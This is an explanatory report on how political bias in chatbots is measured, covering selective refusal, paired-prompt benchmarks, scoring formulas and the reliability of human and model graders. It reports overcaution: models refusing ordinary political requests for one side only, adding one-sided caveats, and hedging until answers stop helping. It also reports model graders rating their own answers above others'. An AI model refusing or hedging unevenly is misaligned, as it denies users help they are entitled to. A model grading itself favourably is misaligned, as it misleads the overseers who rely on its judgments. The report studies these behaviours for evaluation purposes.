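A single refusal is poor evidence of a lean. If a chatbot declines to write a joke about a Democratic senator, its developer may have told it not to mock politicians, or the model may have misclassified the request as harassment. It might also write the joke if the user tried again. But if the same chatbot writes a joke about a Republican senator every time a user asks, a general rule against mocking politicians can't explain the refusal.

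Caveats and demands for evidence also reveal a lean only by comparison. If a chatbot ends an essay for gun control with "critics dispute these figures", the caveat may reflect only caution. It starts to suggest a lean when the matching essay against gun control has no such caveat, even though its figures are equally disputed. Evaluators can check for this with paired prompts, because any habit that affects both answers equally cancels out in the comparison.

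### Selective refusal

Selective refusal means refusing requests about one group or side more often than otherwise identical requests about another. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a non-political example of a model that would not generate stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. The study counts partial refusals separately from full ones, which is also useful for political requests because a model can agree to write a speech and then leave out the part the user wanted.

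Here are two invented political examples:

- A model writes a speech in favour of a wealth tax but declines to write one in favour of a flat tax, because it "does not produce political persuasion". This favours the left.
- A model writes a satirical poem about a Democratic president but declines to write one about a Republican president. This favours the right.

In both examples the model refused the request that concerned the right, but the effects are opposite. Refusing to argue for a side harms it, while refusing to criticise a side protects it. An evaluator therefore has to sort requests by the side they would help, which may not be the side they mention. If every pair contains one request that would help the left and one that would help the right, then:

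selective refusal = (pairs where the model refuses only the right's request − pairs where it refuses only the left's) / all pairs

Suppose a model is given 100 pairs of matching requests, one from the left and one from the right. It refuses both requests in 10 pairs, only the right's request in 12 and only the left's in 2. Its selective refusal is 12 minus 2, or 10 percentage points in the left's favour. The 10 double refusals make the model less useful but do not affect this figure.

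A model can refuse often without refusing selectively. In tests of international conflicts by Abboud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of requests about real countries, but it refused only one version of a pair in 3.8% of cases. Qwen3.5-397B refused about half as often (10.6%), but 12.2% of its pairs had a one-sided refusal. Someone who compared only the overall refusal rates would wrongly conclude that Qwen3.5-397B was the fairer model.

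A comparison can also use the same request from different users. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added user biographies to their questions, Llama 3.1 8B at first refused 34.6% of requests from users described as conservative, 1.6 times its rate for those described as liberal. Refusals also varied by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of questions about abortion and 4.5% of those about Gaza, but a difference between topics does not show which side, if any, is at a disadvantage.

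Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals in an average. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far a model's stance moves with the user's politics, once without refusals and once with each refusal scored as 5, the midpoint of the scale. On abortion, scoring refusals as 5 cut DeepSeek's shift from 1.53 to 0.36 and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02, because both models refused often and the 5s pulled their averages toward the midpoint. On climate change, it raised the shift of Google's Gemma from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma's refusals went to users who were sceptical about the climate, so the 5s changed only those users' average and made the shift look much larger than it was in the real answers. It is safer to leave refusals out of the average and publish each side's refusal rate next to it.

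### Unequal burden of proof

A model applies an unequal burden of proof when it requires more evidence or adds more caveats for one side's claims than for equally well-supported claims from the other side.

To check that the support is equal, an evaluator can keep the evidence the same and change only the result. Suppose a user describes a study of 400 firms in one country and asks what it shows. In one version, a higher minimum wage led to job losses, and in the other, it led to none. If the model objects only to the first version, saying that 400 firms are too few and one country may be unusual, it favours the left. If it raises the same objections only to the second, it favours the right. The study's quality can't explain the difference, but earlier research might if it made one result much more surprising.

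*Clash of Languages* (2026) measured unequal hedging in 11 models on 14 topics, using a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the models hedged the case against a proposal 0.43 points more than the case for it. The gap went in the same direction in all 16 languages tested, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 points, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of English.

As with the Swedish writing tasks, an evaluator would have to mark which side of each topic is left-wing before treating a score for or against a proposal as a lean. The evaluator would also have to check whether the opponents' evidence really is weaker on some topics.

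### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025 the company that makes Claude released a paired-prompt test, together with its prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, reviews of the evidence and direct questions about whether the model would support a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

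- Even-handedness: the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: the answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through counterarguments, caveats or sentences with "however".
- Refusals: the model declines to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
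|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal, but the test conditions differed between models. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results noticeably. GPT-5 might have come closer to Claude if both had run without a system prompt.

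On the second measure, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% (Anthropic first published 28%, then corrected it), Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Grok 4 refused almost no requests, while Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Opus 4.1 5% and Llama 4 9%. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether a model treats the two sides differently. A rate of 46% could mean the model adds counterarguments to 46% of each side's essays, or to 92% of one side's and none of the other's.

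Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same pairs. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Most pairs pass, so high agreement is partly expected by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them, and against that baseline, 92% agreement is a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.56.

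The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4. In a sample of 250 prompts described in the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's stricter grading is better suited to finding subtle bias, but Llama 4's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

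The test has other limits, most of which Anthropic lists. It uses single requests and answers, so it misses anything that develops over a conversation. Every topic counts equally, whether or not voters care about it, and scores vary somewhat from run to run. It is also unclear when to stop adding criteria. Checking only length would miss persuasive wording, but requiring "although" to appear at the same point in both answers would fail almost every pair.

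Anthropic has kept using the test for its newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 scored within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and refused 4.7% of requests. By then it had changed how it graded some answers, which slightly altered the older models' scores, so figures from different months are not strictly comparable.

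In the next month's results, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was more likely than its successor, Opus 5, to treat one side more fully or to attach disclaimers to only one of the two answers. Opus 5 improved mainly on requests to argue for a position, such as persuasive essays.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, the number of unequal pairs fell from about 69 to 23. With so few failures left, the test can hardly distinguish between good models.

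### The Center for AI Safety benchmark

Some of the same models do much worse on a harder test from May 2026. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* matches 50 left-coded subjects with 50 right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and Planned Parenthood with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The model has to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, and each request comes in five wordings, including "Argue that..." and "Tell me how... Don't hold back!". This makes 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 paired queries, or 2,000 answers.

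For Sentiment Consistency, GPT-5.5 read each pair of answers together and rated the difference in their rhetoric as 0 (no bias), 1 (slight) or 2 (frequent), using the catalogue of 38 techniques as a guide. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rated each answer separately from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful). It took off points for refusals, many caveats, moralising, and listing pros and cons when the user had asked for an argument. Phan, Kim and colleagues averaged the ratings and converted them to percentages, with 100% as the best score.

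| Model | Average | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 78.3% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0% | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
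| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 36.3% | 20.9% | 51.6% |

Phan, Kim and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90%. (Anthropic had reported 95% for Opus 4.7, and a different grader or system prompt may explain the gap.) Both models scored below 40% on Sentiment Consistency. A pair of answers can pass Anthropic's test if both are similarly deep and well supported, but it loses points on the new benchmark for any noticeable difference in rhetoric. Many of the new requests also concern famous people and movements, so models have more to draw on than the policy alone.

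The name Helpfulness Consistency is misleading, because the metric averages scores for single answers without comparing them. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as a model that gave both sides half the help they asked for. Only a score near 100% rules out a large gap between the sides. At 95.1%, the two sides' averages can differ by at most 9.8 points, but at GPT-5.5's 76.3%, they could differ by as much as 47.4 points.

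The wording of the request also made a large difference. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 18.0% on Sentiment Consistency when the request began "Tell me how" and 71.0% when it began "Argue that". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.9% and 89.6% on helpfulness with the same two wordings. Users might ask either way, so it would be wrong to treat either result alone as the model's true score.

GPT-5.5 also graded its own answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models and report that the ranking stayed the same. The trained Qwen model did come first with every grader. But among the six frontier models that all four graders scored, GPT-5.5 came first by its own grading and fourth with each of the other three graders. The differences were small, so the benchmark probably does not rank these six models reliably.

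### Hedging everything and arguing anything

The benchmark has two scores because a model could do well on either one by taking a shortcut. For example, it could hedge everything, so that its answers about Obama and Reagan are equally evasive. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, came close to doing this. Its Sentiment Consistency was 48.6%, higher than that of any frontier model in the table, but its Helpfulness Consistency was 24.4%.

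A system prompt can push a newer model in the same direction. On Anthropic's website, Claude Opus 4.7's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, which developers who use the model directly do not get. When Phan, Kim and colleagues added these instructions, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many fully helpful answers became partially helpful. The average of the two scores barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%.

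Whether that is a loss depends on what users should get when they ask for one side's case. The Center for AI Safety's grader allows a brief caveat but penalises a long discussion of opposing views. Under Forum AI's standards, a one-sided argument also counts as neutral if the user asked for one. Anthropic, by contrast, counts opposing perspectives as a sign of balance. In its July results, Opus 5 included them in 75.8% of answers on the company's website, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Counterarguments might annoy a student preparing for a debate but would help someone who takes the essay as a fair summary.

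The other shortcut is to argue anything, however exaggerated, for whichever side the user names. Phan, Kim and colleagues write that a model that does this would score well on helpfulness and badly on sentiment, because each answer would be manipulative. This does not quite follow from their grading instructions, which cover differences between the two answers. If a model attacked Obama and Reagan with the same exaggerations, a grader following the instructions should find no asymmetry. Grok 4.1 Fast complied with nearly every "Argue that" request and still did well on both measures, scoring 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment. An evaluator needs a separate accuracy check to catch equal exaggeration.

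The team then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, to avoid both shortcuts, using about 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the prompts asked how good or bad something was, and the model was rewarded for a substantial answer. The other half asked the model to tell the user about a topic, and the reward was highest for a helpful answer midway between a left-wing and a right-wing sample answer.

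Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Some of the gain may come from practice, since half of the training prompts closely resembled one of the test's five wordings. But the model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs, which were worded quite differently, so some of the gain carried over to other wordings. The sample answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, remain a weakness. If its right-wing samples were milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would be left of centre, and training would move the model's answers towards it.

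### Signed and absolute differences

A model that always favours the left and a model that favours each side half the time can get the same consistency score. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to keep the direction of each difference. Let dᵢ be the score for the answer that helps the left in pair i, minus the score for the answer that helps the right. A positive number then means that the left got the better treatment. Over n pairs:

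average signed difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

average absolute difference = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

Suppose five pairs favour the left and five favour the right, each by one point. The average signed difference is (5 − 5) / 10 = 0, and the average absolute difference is (5 + 5) / 10 = 1. The model has no overall lean, but it treats the sides unequally on every issue. If all ten pairs favoured the left by one point, both averages would be 1.

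Evaluators should report both the signed average and the absolute average. If a model is unfair to gun owners and equally unfair to trade unions, the two biases cancel out in the signed average and the model looks fair. The absolute average captures this unfairness, but it doesn't show which side the model treats worse overall.

The average absolute difference also needs a baseline, because answers vary by chance and chance differences do not cancel out once their signs are removed. If a fair model's differences followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average absolute value would still be about 0.4. An evaluator can measure this baseline by sending the same request twice and comparing the two answers.

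The Center for AI Safety could publish a signed score without any new grading. Its grader already records whether each biased pair favours the left, the right or neither, but the headline score leaves this out. GPT-5.5's 38.0% means an average bias of 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the signed average could be anything from 1.24 towards the left to 1.24 towards the right. Anthropic's score also leaves out direction. The roughly 23 pairs that Mythos 5.1 failed could be evenly split or could all favour one side.

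Rozado's comparison of chatbots' tone towards left-wing and right-wing public figures shows which side they treat more favourably. But it uses group averages without matching individuals, so praise for one conservative could hide hostility to another.

### Whether the pairs are equivalent

The main objection to these tests is that two subjects may deserve different treatment. Several of the Center for AI Safety's pairs are open to it:

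- Islam and Christianity are both large religions, but Muslims are a small minority in the United States. A developer might reasonably worry more about hostile text aimed at them.
- Empathy and Logic do not belong to parties. Many people on the left would object to the idea that logic is right-wing, and many on the right would say the same about empathy.
- Hasan Piker is a left-wing streamer with harsh critics of his own, but Nick Fuentes is a white nationalist known for antisemitic remarks. A model that describes Fuentes more negatively may simply be accurate.
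- Systemic Racism is the counterpart of Rugged Individualism. One names an injustice and the other an ideal, so "Tell me how good systemic racism is" is a much stranger request than its partner.

Phan, Kim and colleagues reply that they chose recognisable counterparts in US and Western debate and used the left and right labels only to build comparisons. This fairly describes the pairing of Obama and Reagan, but it doesn't justify the pairs above.

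A better defence is that a few bad pairs cannot explain the results, since each pair counts for only 2% of the score. Suppose ten of the 50 were invalid and GPT-5.5 got the worst possible Sentiment Consistency on all ten. Without them, its score would rise from 38.0% to 47.5%, which is still far from equal treatment. Every model also gets the same pairs, so bad ones don't easily explain why Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost twice as high as Grok 4.3.

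The religion pair is also hard to dismiss, because GPT-5.5 stated a general rule and applied it to only one religion. In the example the paper prints, the model refused to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion", then produced a ten-point attack on Christianity that ranged from covered-up abuse to authoritarian politics. A developer could defend extra care for a minority, but it should then state that policy so that users know why the answers differ.

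Still, a score of 100% is the wrong target, because a model that praised Fuentes and Piker equally would get full marks for that pair, even though the paper's catalogue lists false balance, or equal treatment of unequal arguments, as a form of bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focus on factual accuracy appear biased because the facts support one side of a dispute. Part of any measured gap may therefore be correct behaviour.

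Evaluators can reduce the problem by pairing opposite positions on the same question, as Anthropic does, or by swapping names in an otherwise identical text. Even a perfect swap doesn't remove it. In Abboud and colleagues' swapped conflict descriptions, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of only one version in 22.3% of pairs, possibly because one country attacking another can be far more plausible than the reverse. The researchers do not regard this as harmless, because users who ask about the two versions still get different analyses. But if plausibility is the cause, there may be no favouritism to correct, and the remedy is to train the model to analyse a hypothetical on its own terms.

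Before running a test, an evaluator could ask people from both sides whether each pair is fair and drop the ones that either side rejects. The evaluator could also publish the results for each pair, so that readers can remove any pairs they distrust and recalculate the score.

### Even-handed on request, leaning when asked

A model can write equally good essays for both sides of an issue and still give answers that favour one side when the question is open. If one user asks for an essay against the death penalty and another asks for one in favour, each request specifies the position, and the model only has to supply arguments. If a third user asks whether the state should abolish the death penalty, the request doesn't specify a side, so the answer depends on the model's defaults.

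Anthropic's test includes some direct questions about the model's own view, but only a small share of the test consists of them. Its 1,350 pairs are consistent with one pair for each combination of 150 topics and nine task types. If direct questions are one of those types, a model could side with the left in all 150 of those pairs, treat both sides equally in the rest and still score 89%. An evaluator who wants to know about a model's own views should score these questions separately.

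Models can rank in opposite orders on lean and even-handedness. In *The Washington Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 leaned much further left than Grok 4.3. But when Phan, Kim and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts, Grok 4.3 scored 53% for even-handedness and GPT-5.5 scored 90%.

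## Who does the grading: the public, experts and language models

Changing the grader can alter a result as much as changing the test. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave four language models the same encyclopedia articles about politicians and the same written definition of neutrality. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. Members of the public and experts also disagree, for different reasons, so an evaluator needs to know how each kind of grader tends to go wrong.

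### The public and perceived slant

The main evidence on perceived slant is a 2025 survey by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) explains that the researchers wanted answers like those an ordinary user would get, and that they added some questions suggested by respondents.

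Respondents compared two answers at a time and did not know which models had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer describes in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. A simple way to turn such judgments into a score is:

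slant = (judgments of Republican slant − judgments of Democratic slant) / all judgments

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21. On the scale above, −0.17 means that out of every 100 judgments, Democratic ones outnumber Republican ones by 17. That could be 17 Democratic and no Republican judgments, or 45 Democratic and 28 Republican, so a small score does not mean that few people saw a slant.

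When graders judge answers in pairs, a model's score may also depend on which models it is compared with. A mild slant is easier to overlook beside a strong one, so a model's score could change in a new survey with different models even if its answers stayed the same.

On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven.

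Because Republicans and Democrats rate models differently, the overall score depends on who takes part. If Republicans gave a model −0.20 and Democrats gave it −0.05, a sample with equal numbers of each would give −0.125, and a sample that was 70% Republican would give −0.155. Any mix of the two groups would give a score below zero. When both parties see a lean in the same direction, that direction is therefore more reliable than any estimate of its size.

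The results go out of date quickly. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a second round with models released by late summer 2025. Grok had the strongest left slant, and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. By June 2026, a newer Grok had almost no net lean in *The Washington Post*'s test.

The survey probably also overstated how slanted a chatbot's answers are in an ordinary chat. Schaul (2026), the *Post* reporter who ran that test, writes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the survey allowed longer answers but otherwise used the same system prompt. That prompt made answers more one-sided in the independent replication.

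Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. It is unclear how much respondents were reacting to fairer arguments and how much to words that sound fair. An answer that treats the two sides unequally can still sound balanced to a reader who does not know what is missing. Readers may notice a missing argument by comparing two models' answers, unless both models leave it out.

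### Whether readers mistake facts for slant

An accurate answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes the facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, for two reasons. Most of their questions involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. If respondents had only been objecting to unwelcome facts, Democrats should have seen little slant in answers that suited their party.

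The first reason works well for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is just. It works less well for tariffs, which were also on the list, because there is much evidence about their economic effects. The independent replication of the *Post*'s test, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, argues that an answer reporting this evidence can count as left-leaning merely because Republicans now view tariffs more favourably than they used to.

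The second reason rules out simple partisan resentment, but a Democrat can recognise a true statement as something Democrats often say and label it as left-leaning. Agreement between the parties shows that readers share an idea of what each party sounds like, but it doesn't show that an answer departs from the evidence. A more direct test would give readers correct answers to clear-cut factual questions and count how many still saw a slant. Hall and his coauthors planned such a study in 2025, and Hall thought that even a plain, factual tone might strike readers as biased.

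### Experts and written standards

Experts can notice things most readers cannot, such as a missing argument, a misdescribed law or a caveat stronger than the evidence warrants. But they are slow and expensive. Forum AI's final test used about 160 expert-labelled answers, whereas ten of the survey's respondents could together judge more than that.

Written standards ensure that experts are answering the same question. Without them, one expert might fail an answer for omitting an argument while another passes it because everything in it is correct. Experts who disagree when using written standards can at least identify the rule they read differently. They still disagree considerably, especially about which side an answer favours, where Forum AI's experts reached an alpha of only 0.65.

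When experts disagree about an answer's lean, a senior colleague can choose the final label. This gives each answer a single label, which an evaluator needs to test an automated grader, but it does not make the label impartial. If the colleague leans one way, that lean affects the labels of the disputed answers. Evaluators should therefore keep the experts' original labels and publish how often the colleague sided with each expert.

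Recruiting equal numbers from both parties only partly balances a panel. Economists, journalists and intelligence analysts may differ from ordinary voters in their own party. For example, a Democratic and a Republican economist may share a view of free trade that many voters in both parties reject. Professional raters of news outlets also disagree with each other. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that Ad Fontes Media consistently places some outlets closer to the centre than AllSides does.

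An evaluator can measure how much a panel's politics matter by comparing the labels from each party's members. Suppose the Democratic experts label 20 of 100 answers left and 15 right, while the Republican experts label 35 left and 10 right. The net lean is 5 points to the left by the Democrats' labels and 25 by the Republicans'. Publishing only the average of 15 would hide how much the result depends on who graded. If the two groups produced nearly the same figure, the panel's partisan balance would hardly matter.

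Experts can also provide a standard for comparison without grading any answers. Vlahos and colleagues studied which politicians each encyclopedia favoured, and took the politicians' positions from existing expert ratings of their parties. Asking a language model for those positions would have been circular, because the grader's bias could have influenced the categories used to detect that bias.

### How language models misplace the centre

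A language model can grade thousands of answers in a day, so most recent tests use one. It typically receives the question, the answer and instructions, and returns a label or a number with a short explanation. The evaluator can first calibrate the model on texts whose lean is already known.

*PoliticsBench* did this with three graders that had shown different leans in early trials: Grok 4.1 (furthest right), GPT-4.1 mini (furthest left) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in between). They rated how strongly a text expressed each of ten values, such as egalitarianism or respect for tradition. A weighted formula then turned the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores for the three control texts were:

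| Control text | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.76 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.59 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.57 |

The graders separated the partisan texts easily, but they placed the balanced text 35 points from the left-wing one and 78 points from the right-wing one. The scoring formula may partly explain this difference. One of the ten values is "nuanced pragmatism", which appears to count as liberal, with "moral certainty" as its conservative counterpart. A text would then score further left for carefully weighing both sides.

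If the balanced text marks the true centre, Claude's benchmark score falls from 24.8 points left of centre to 9.3, and Llama's falls from 38.6 to 23.1. Grok's score of −7.8 was too close to zero to count as a lean, given how much it varied across the 20 scenarios. Measured from the balanced text, it would be −23.3, a clear lean to the right. This correction is rough because it relies on a single text and assumes that text really was balanced.

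In a larger test, Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 news articles and asked them to rate each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The models' ratings averaged 0.26 points further left than the reference ratings, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. For articles from centrist outlets, fewer than half the ratings were correct.

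The reference ratings are imperfect because they describe the outlet, not the article. A model that rates a plain weather report from a far-right website "centre" may be correct, but the test counts this as an error to the left. The sample also contributes to the shift, because its right-wing outlets were further from the centre than its left-wing ones. A grader that rated every article "centre" would have an average error of about −0.09, a third of the total.

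Sakhawat and colleagues also report that models recognised far-left content about nine times as often as far-right content (19.2% versus 2.1%). This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the far-left figure covers only 78 ratings by 26 models, which works out at three articles.

In both of these tests, graders placed text too far left, which would exaggerate a left lean. This is the opposite of the error one might expect from a left-leaning grader, who could see left-wing text as normal and miss its lean. Sakhawat and colleagues found no relationship between a model's economic position on political quizzes and its errors in rating economic news. GPT-5 nano, for example, landed on the left of the Political Compass, but its rating errors leaned further right than any other model's. People did the grading in the Westwood, Grimmer and Hall survey, so badly calibrated models cannot explain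 the left lean in its results.

### Why agreement does not show that graders are right

The three *PoliticsBench* graders agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. They agreed most closely on the balanced text, which they seem to have graded wrongly. Models learn from similar text and often from similar human feedback, so they can make the same mistake. Agreement statistics would not reveal a shared mistake, because they measure only how much graders differ from each other.

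A shared error of this kind can create a lean from nothing. Suppose the true scores of 100 answers are spread evenly from 50 points right of centre to 50 points left, and an evaluator labels an answer left or right if it scores more than 20 points from zero. If the grader places every answer 15 points too far left, the counts change as follows:

| | Left | No clear lean | Right | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
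| Accurate zero | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Zero shifted by 15 points | 45 | 40 | 15 | 30 points left |

Suppose a grader labels 100 answers and mistakes 15 with no clear lean for left-leaning and 15 right-leaning ones for having no clear lean. The number of answers labelled as having no clear lean is still correct, so checking that number wouldn't reveal the errors. Two graders who made the same errors would agree on all 100 labels, for a perfect kappa of 1.

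Comparing chatbots does not always solve the problem. If every answer from one chatbot is really 10 points left of centre, none should count as left, but after the shift they all would. A chatbot whose answers are all 40 points left of centre would get the same labels with or without the shift. The shift would therefore erase a large difference between the two chatbots' labels.

Correlation with human ratings cannot reveal a shifted zero either. Fu and colleagues had three volunteers from their own laboratory rate 100 answers for the side and strength of any lean. The volunteers' average ratings correlated at 0.63 with those of three model graders. This was a demanding test, because the researchers took the answers from the condition on which the models agreed least. The correlation would have been the same if the models had placed every answer three points further left.

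Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. Abboud and colleagues had two people score 50 pairs of answers about international conflicts without seeing the scores from two model graders, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7. The researchers picked half the pairs at random and the other half because they had produced the most disagreement. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

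| Comparison | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On ordinary pairs, the two models did almost equally well. On difficult pairs, people agreed with each other only slightly less, but the models agreed with people much less, especially GLM. An evaluator looking for subtle bias will probably find many difficult cases, so an agreement figure from a random sample may be too optimistic. In the *Post*'s relatively easy test, an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, matched the reporter's labels 98% of the time, but it only had to apply three simple labels to very short answers.

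### Checks on a model grader

Control texts are the most direct way to check the zero point. An evaluator needs many of them on different topics, and people from both sides should confirm beforehand that the balanced ones are balanced. If the controls consistently score 15 points too far left, the evaluator can correct the counts in the example by moving the cut-offs to 35 points left and 5 points right.

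Swapping party labels is another check and does not require a balanced text. The evaluator takes an answer that praises a fictional Democratic governor, changes "Democratic" to "Republican" and grades both versions. With scores to the left counted as positive:

shift = (score of the original + score of the swapped version) / 2

A grader with an accurate zero should give opposite scores, such as +20 and −20, to a text and a copy with the parties swapped. If the scores are +30 and −10, the shift is 10 points to the left. Fictional politicians are safest for this test, because swapping the parties of real ones makes the text false, and the grader may react to the error.

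Hiding names tests whether the grader responds to reputation instead of the text. Abboud and colleagues replaced the country names in some of their pairs, and Claude's scores barely changed. They also graded every pair twice, reversing the order of the two answers the second time, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

Hiding which chatbot wrote an answer may do little to stop language models from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each model ranked its own medical answers with how other models ranked the same answers. Every model ranked its own higher than the others did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A model may prefer text that resembles its own, which it can do without recognising the author. Political answers may differ from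 medical ones, but an evaluator should not rely on anonymity alone.

Using graders from different companies helps to show which results depend on the choice of grader. In *Clash of Languages*, three such graders rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs even-handed, so the strictest found about five times as many faults as the most lenient. Yet they agreed on which topics had the most faults and which side benefited. In Abboud and colleagues' study, GLM gave higher bias scores than Claude, but the two ranked the seven models almost identically. Evaluators should publish each grader's figures separately, because an average hides these differences.

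Giving the panel written rules may not make its members agree more. When Vlahos and colleagues removed their definition of neutrality and regraded a sample of articles, 86% of the labels stayed the same. This eases the concern that the definition's wording drove the labels, but it also suggests that the definition did little to give DeepSeek and Claude a common threshold.

Human checks are most useful where model graders disagree. In the replication of the *Post*'s test, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 93.8% of Claude Fable 5's labels, but Fable 5 accepted only 84.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the disagreements were over answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which Fable 5 was more likely to label "both". Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the disputed labels and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 90.2% of them. The replicator then read 20 of the disputed answers and agreed with GPT-5.6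 Sol and Gemini on 19.

People should also check a random sample of the answers on which all the models agree, because the models may share an error. The replicator did a similar check by grading 30 answers before seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, and agreed with every label. Even with full agreement on 30 answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The replicator was also arguing that the *Post* was wrong, so the check would have been more convincing with a second reader who accepted the *Post*'s conclusion.

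### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 to grade its own models, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude and its competitors. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall calls both studies serious but argues that companies should not grade themselves. A model may fail to detect a bias it acquired in training, and Hall's research with Westwood and Grimmer found that models' judgments of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Even an accurate result might not persuade the public if it came from the company being graded.

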